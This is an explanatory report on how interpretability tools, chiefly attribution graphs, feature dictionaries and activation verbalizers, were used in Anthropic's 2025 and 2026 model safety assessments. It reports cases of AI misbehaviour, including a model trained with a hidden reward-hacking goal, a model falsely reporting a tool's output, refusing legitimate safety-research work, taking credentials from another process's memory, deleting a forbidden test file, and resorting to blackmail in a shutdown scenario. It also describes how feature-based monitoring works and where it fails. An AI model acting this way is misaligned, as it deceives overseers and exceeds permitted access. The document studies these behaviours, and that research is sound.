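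The researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever reach the frontier. Making the model larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but they had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also report early results on using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. That would avoid replacing the dense model, but the sparse model, like a transcoder, would be a stand-in that may work differently from the original.

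## Claude Opus 4.6: attribution graphs in the safety assessment of a production model

Anthropic has full access to its models and the compute to train dictionaries for them, so its safety assessments are a good place to look for practical uses of circuit tracing. In February 2026, the company used attribution graphs in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest frontier model, to help explain two behaviours.

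### The 2025 baseline

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves and gave no rule for what counts as satisfying. Their published examples all come from that quarter, a selection they call biased. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

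One example shows why the failures are hard to interpret. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Changing these features affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the graphs could not show whether Haiku had not planned or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

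The part of the study closest to a safety audit concerns a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained this model on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the model, using only pretraining text and the fictional documents. One feature for the biases was active on all 100 test prompts in chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without the chat format.

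According to the documents, reward models like poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model had never been rewarded for this, but it added such a verse in about 85% of samples. In the graph for the verse's first word, "And", the bias features got their input mainly from chat-format features. Together with poetry features, the bias features promoted adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

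The graphs also separated two causes of similar behaviour. The model had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, but in the graph for this behaviour the path from the bias features was weak, and most of the influence came from ordinary recipe features that promoted "chocolate" directly. Training had apparently built in the habit as well as the general strategy of pleasing reward models. The distinction is useful to an auditor because removing the strategy might leave the habit in place. However, the researchers knew what their colleagues had trained the model to do, so the experiment shows that graphs can describe a known hidden goal, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

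### Three tools for Opus 4.6

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers investigated particular behaviours with three main tools:

- **Sparse autoencoder features.** The researchers trained one autoencoder on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They used it to see which concepts were active on a transcript and to search training transcripts for worrying ones.
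- **Activation oracles.** An activation oracle is a language model that reads another model's activations. Earlier oracles answered specific questions. Anthropic instead finetuned an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 to take the activations on one token and write 256 tokens of free-form explanation.
- **Attribution graphs.** The researchers computed these for some transcripts of interest, with features from weakly causal crosscoders in place of a cross-layer transcoder.

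Weakly causal crosscoders read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct it at that layer and later ones. Like the residual-stream autoencoders that Kamath and colleagues used on Haiku, they can help explain attention scores, but their effects through the MLPs are non-linear.

The card does not include the crosscoders' dictionary size, their L0 or the share of influence that passed through error nodes. Haiku's reconstruction error of about a fifth cannot substitute for these figures, because it was measured with a different kind of dictionary on a smaller model. The card also omits how many transcripts the researchers tried to trace, so the two successes do not give a success rate to compare with Haiku's rate of a quarter.

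### A misreported tool result

The first graph concerns a misreported tool output. In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes received a wrong or surprising result from a tool and claimed that the tool had returned the expected one. In one transcript, the model had to report a program's result. The tool returned 492, but the correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

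An initial look at the autoencoder features turned up some related to bugs and deception. This raised the possibility that the model was misleading the user on purpose, and the researchers computed a graph to find out. It contained two competing routes to the answer:

1. The model attended to the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. This route promoted 492.
2. The model also attended to the user's message, where an "ends in 91" feature was active. The model had worked out the answer while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool. This route promoted 491, and it was stronger.

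As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first route adds 6 to the logit of 492, the second adds 8 to the logit of 491, and nothing else separates the two answers. The model then picks 491 with a probability of about 88%. On this account, the false report occurs because the model retrieves the number from the wrong place.

After the model wrote 491, autoencoder features for deception and mistakes became active. On the token after the number, the oracle described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote a question asking whether the output was really 491. Anthropic concludes that the model produced the wrong report by attending to its earlier answer and then registered that the report was misleading.

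This is the clearest case in which a graph changed a conclusion. Features alone had pointed to deception, and no list of active features could show that the deception-related ones became active too late to explain the number. However, the card reports no intervention on this transcript. The obvious one would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the user's message and see whether the model then reports 492. The published explanation also doesn't cover why the model attended more effectively to its own answer, which is the question that matters for an agent's reliability. The attention method that Kamath and colleagues developed might have helped to answer it.

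The lack of a deception feature in the graph also proves little, as with the missing feature for six fingers. Anthropic's interpretation is still more plausible, because a strong path from a correct earlier calculation is enough to explain the number.

### An answer learned from a wrong label

The second graph concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. In one training transcript, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote in its reasoning that it kept typing 48 by accident, and it gave 48 as its final answer.

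Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems labelled with wrong answers. The correct answer for this triangle was 24, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The researchers computed a graph for the "48" in the model's answer and traced it to a "say 48" feature, which was already active while the model read the problem. They concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that this memory competed with its correct reasoning.

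Here the training record is an independent check, because it explains where a memorised 48 would come from. The activation oracle's output is consistent with this explanation. On a token from the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem with the standard answer 48. The graph added less than in the first case, since the wrong label and the oracle's text already suggested the same cause. It did add a causal link from the feature on the problem statement to the output, whereas the oracle describes only what one token's activations contain. The card again reports no intervention, such as suppressing "say 48" to see whether the model settles on 24.

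Both graphs trace a number back to the earlier part of the text that supplied it. A token map like those from FlashTrace might have pointed to the same places with much less compute, but it could not have shown that the user's message carried a finished answer ending in 91, or that the triangle problem had triggered a memory. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with a simpler method, so it is hard to judge how much the features added.

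### What the other tools contributed

In the card's chapters on alignment and model welfare, attribution graphs appear in two investigations, while autoencoder features and activation oracles appear in about six each.

| Behaviour | Attribution graph | Autoencoder features | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported tool result | The number came from an earlier calculation | Deception features active, including after the answer | Described the reply as deceptive |
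| Answer thrashing | "48" came from a feature on the problem statement | Panic, frustration and self-criticism | Gave 48 as the standard answer |
| Replying in another language | Not used | A Russia feature, early in the user's message | Named the language long before the reply, in five transcripts |
| Refusing to help with safety research | Not used | Harm and deception features on the request itself | Described a harmful request that calls for refusal |
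| Suspecting a test | Not used | Active for relevant reasons in about 1 in 1,000 training transcripts | Found awareness that the model did not mention |
| Recalling a fictional test scenario | Not used | Not used | Named the fictional company although the reply did not |

In the refusal case, the researchers relied on features without a graph. Opus 4.6 declined to help disguise test prompts so that a model couldn't recognise them as tests, arguing that this would undermine safety evaluations. The reason made little sense, because the task was meant to improve those evaluations, and the researchers wondered whether it was a cover story. They found features for harm and deception on the user's request, before the model started to reply, and no new ones when it gave its reason. They concluded that the model had interpreted the request as harmful. The timing supports this reading but doesn't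 prove that those features caused the refusal.

The researchers tested causal effects mainly by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting one. They built a vector from the difference between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe an ordinary conversation. Subtracting it made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. This kind of steering works on whole conversations and needs no dictionary. It shows that a representation affects behaviour, but not the steps through which it does so.

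### Later assessments in 2026

Two months later, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The interpretability methods it lists include autoencoder features, vectors for emotions and personality traits, steering, and activation verbalizers (the new name for Anthropic's activation oracles), but not attribution graphs. The closest method is a gradient calculation, which the researchers sometimes used to find the autoencoder features that most influenced an output. This amounts to a single step of a graph, from one layer directly to the output.

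The new element was the scale of the monitoring. During training, the researchers regularly sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of features related to topics such as deception, cheating and distress. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which, for instance, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work.

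Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, follows the same pattern. The sections of its chapter on model internals cover monitoring activations, awareness of being evaluated and awareness of being graded. No section heading is about graphs or circuits.

In a May 2026 update, Anthropic researchers describe assembling features into attribution graphs as a routine part of their work. A June update lists graphs as one use for a feature once it is found, along with monitoring other transcripts. According to the June update, finding features is slow because even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

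As a remedy, it proposes training an autoencoder on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation. A turn of 500 tokens with 100 active features per token has 50,000 activations to read, while the turn-averaged version has only 100. In a test on an open model with 7 billion parameters, a judge model preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were worse at picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% against 95%. The method speeds up the search for concepts, but a turn-averaged feature doesn't show which token a graph should start from.

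Verbalizers avoid the reading problem in another way, by producing text that anyone on an assessment team can read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which appears to present the finished form of the method, describes the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as complex objects that trained people have to interpret.

So tools that take less work seem to have replaced graphs in routine assessment, and graphs have become a specialised method for a few transcripts. The difference in effort is large enough to explain this. As a control for its tests, Anthropic checked 465 internal coding transcripts of Mythos Preview, with about 2,700 turns by the model, for signs that the model thought it was in an evaluation. The verbalizer explained one token per turn. At 256 tokens per explanation, that is about 700,000 tokens of text, which another model can grade. One graph per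 turn would mean 2,700 graphs and, at three hours of reading per graph, about 8,100 hours, or four years of work for one person.

### What the cheaper tools leave open

Verbalizers can make errors that are hard to spot. Anthropic calls them a non-mechanistic technique that may invent details, and relies on concepts that recur across tokens. In one case, the model deleted a test file it was not allowed to change, and the verbalizer's output mentioned graders on about 10% of the tokens. The autoencoder had no matching feature. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. That is plausible, but the verbalizer could also have described something that the activations did not represent. Anthropic did not test whether this apparent awareness of graders affected the model's behavior.

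Steering has a different weakness, which is that a feature's label may not be enough to predict the effect of steering it. In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched the memory of another process for them. An "unsafe and risky code" feature was active, and subtracting it made the model drop the search and work by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model refused and called the task unsafe. The feature appears to represent both the risky action and the objection to it.

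The tools could not show why the model went ahead with the risky command in the same transcript. Features for security risks were active, but so were features for trying again after a failure and for looking for another method. The researchers speculate that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. This question is similar to the one about 491 and 492, in which two routes competed. A graph of the token at which the model chose the command might show which route won and what contributed to it. It might also fail to do so, because the decision may have built up over many turns and each graph covers one token.

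The May update gives further evidence that labels are a poor guide to causes. When Anthropic researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active, with similar labels, example texts and effects on the output vocabulary. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other changed nothing. They differed because the first connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing the second did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

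To find a feature's typical targets, the researchers took its direct weights to later features and adjusted them for how often the two are active together on ordinary text, which let them rank the connections for all prompts at once. They tested this on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with only one feature that changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so with five features, second place scores 0.25. Random ranking averages 0.5.

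| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example texts and connected features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual labels, the model did barely better than chance. This weakens conclusions that rest only on a deception feature being active, but it doesn't mean that feature labels are useless in general, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult groups. Connections improved the ranking, but even the best score was closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

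The researchers also applied the idea to a safety test. In an invented scenario, an assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Without drawing a graph of any single prompt, the researchers found that only one of several "desperation" features connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for talking about it. Strengthening that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect.

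### Could a laboratory trace much more?

Anthropic had working crosscoders for Opus 4.6, a frontier model, in time for its release, so the cost of training a dictionary does not rule out tracing at a large company. The same dictionary works for every transcript, so the company can also spread that cost over many questions.

Some evidence suggests that a dictionary also keeps working when the model changes. Anthropic trained its autoencoder on one snapshot of Opus 4.6 during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The autoencoder's error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. In the hidden-goal study, a transcoder trained without any chat data still had features that explained behaviour in chats. The work on connections suggests another form of reuse, since a table of typical connections only has to be computed once.

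AI agents could do much of the reading. Claude already filters flagged transcripts in Anthropic's monitoring. In the work on neurons, a language model described groups of neurons about as well as an expert by one measure, though some of its labels were misleading. If agents could also propose interventions, run them and correct the labels, the four years of reading in the example above would require compute rather than human time. The ranking test with Opus 4.7 suggests that agents would need many interventions and information about connections as well as labels.

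Frequent releases make reuse harder. Anthropic published four system cards in just over eight weeks: one for Opus 4.8 on May 28, one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (*System Card*, 2026) on June 9, one for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 and one for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. If each new model needs its own dictionary, the researchers have a few weeks to train it, find the interesting transcripts and trace them.

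Low reconstruction error may not be enough to carry an analysis over to another model, even between snapshots of the same model. When Anthropic compared versions of Mythos Preview, the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which made it hard to link changes in behaviour to changes in activation. An old dictionary may still describe what a new model represents even though the connections between its features have changed. Researchers would then have to recompute the graphs and repeat the interventions, even if they could keep the dictionary.

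Coverage is the other reason for doubt. If graphs work on about a quarter of prompts, an assessment team cannot rely on getting one for the transcript that worries it most. The success rate could well be lower on long agent transcripts, since Haiku's prompts were mostly short and the worrying episodes in Mythos Preview ran over many commands and tool results. Both Opus 4.6 graphs explain a single number, which is an easy target because the output is one clear choice. There is no such obvious token to explain when a model decides to look for another process's credentials.

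These limits will matter more if the risks grow. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Explaining why a model acted harmfully would be valuable in such cases, even if it took weeks.

### Why outsiders cannot check the results

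Reproducing the graph for 491 requires the model's activations at every layer, gradients from backward passes, and a dictionary trained on activations from billions of tokens. Users of Opus 4.6 can send and receive text, but they cannot train a dictionary on the model or intervene on its features.

Text-only methods such as AttriCoT, which removes steps from the reasoning, are restricted too. The public interface to Opus 4.6 does not let users write the beginning of the model's reply, as Anthropic notes in describing one of its own experiments. Outsiders therefore can't restart the model from the middle of an edited answer.

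Outsiders would struggle to reproduce some of the behaviour. Anthropic saw answer thrashing in training and doesn't expect it to be common in ordinary use, and several other case studies come from earlier snapshots that the company never released. An outsider who failed to reproduce one of these behaviours would learn little from the failure.

The published evidence is also less detailed than in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues released interactive versions of their graphs, so readers could inspect individual features and connections and disagree with how the features were grouped. The system card has a simplified diagram and a few example features for the misreported tool result, and one sentence about the graph for the triangle problem. Readers cannot see how much of the influence passed through error nodes or what the researchers left out.

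Outside testers had some early access to Opus 4.6 for other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage safety research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received two early versions in late January. The model mentioned that it was being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without much more work, so it decided against a formal assessment. Neither organisation's summary describes any access to the model's activations.

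This matters most for results like the first graph, which replaced a worrying explanation of Anthropic's own product with a more benign one. To its credit, Anthropic also published the evidence that pointed the other way, including the deception features that followed the false report, but readers cannot check the graph themselves.

Researchers could test Anthropic's account indirectly on an open model with public transcoders. The largest such model has 27 billion parameters. They could give the model a tool that returns wrong sums, then trace whether an answer from the user's message displaces the tool's result. If it does, Anthropic's account would be more plausible, though still not confirmed for Opus 4.6.

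Anthropic could allow a direct check without releasing the model's weights. It could publish the full graphs with their error nodes, along with the number of transcripts it tried to trace. It could also let an outside tester choose the transcripts and specify the interventions in advance, then run them on its own computers and hand over all the results.
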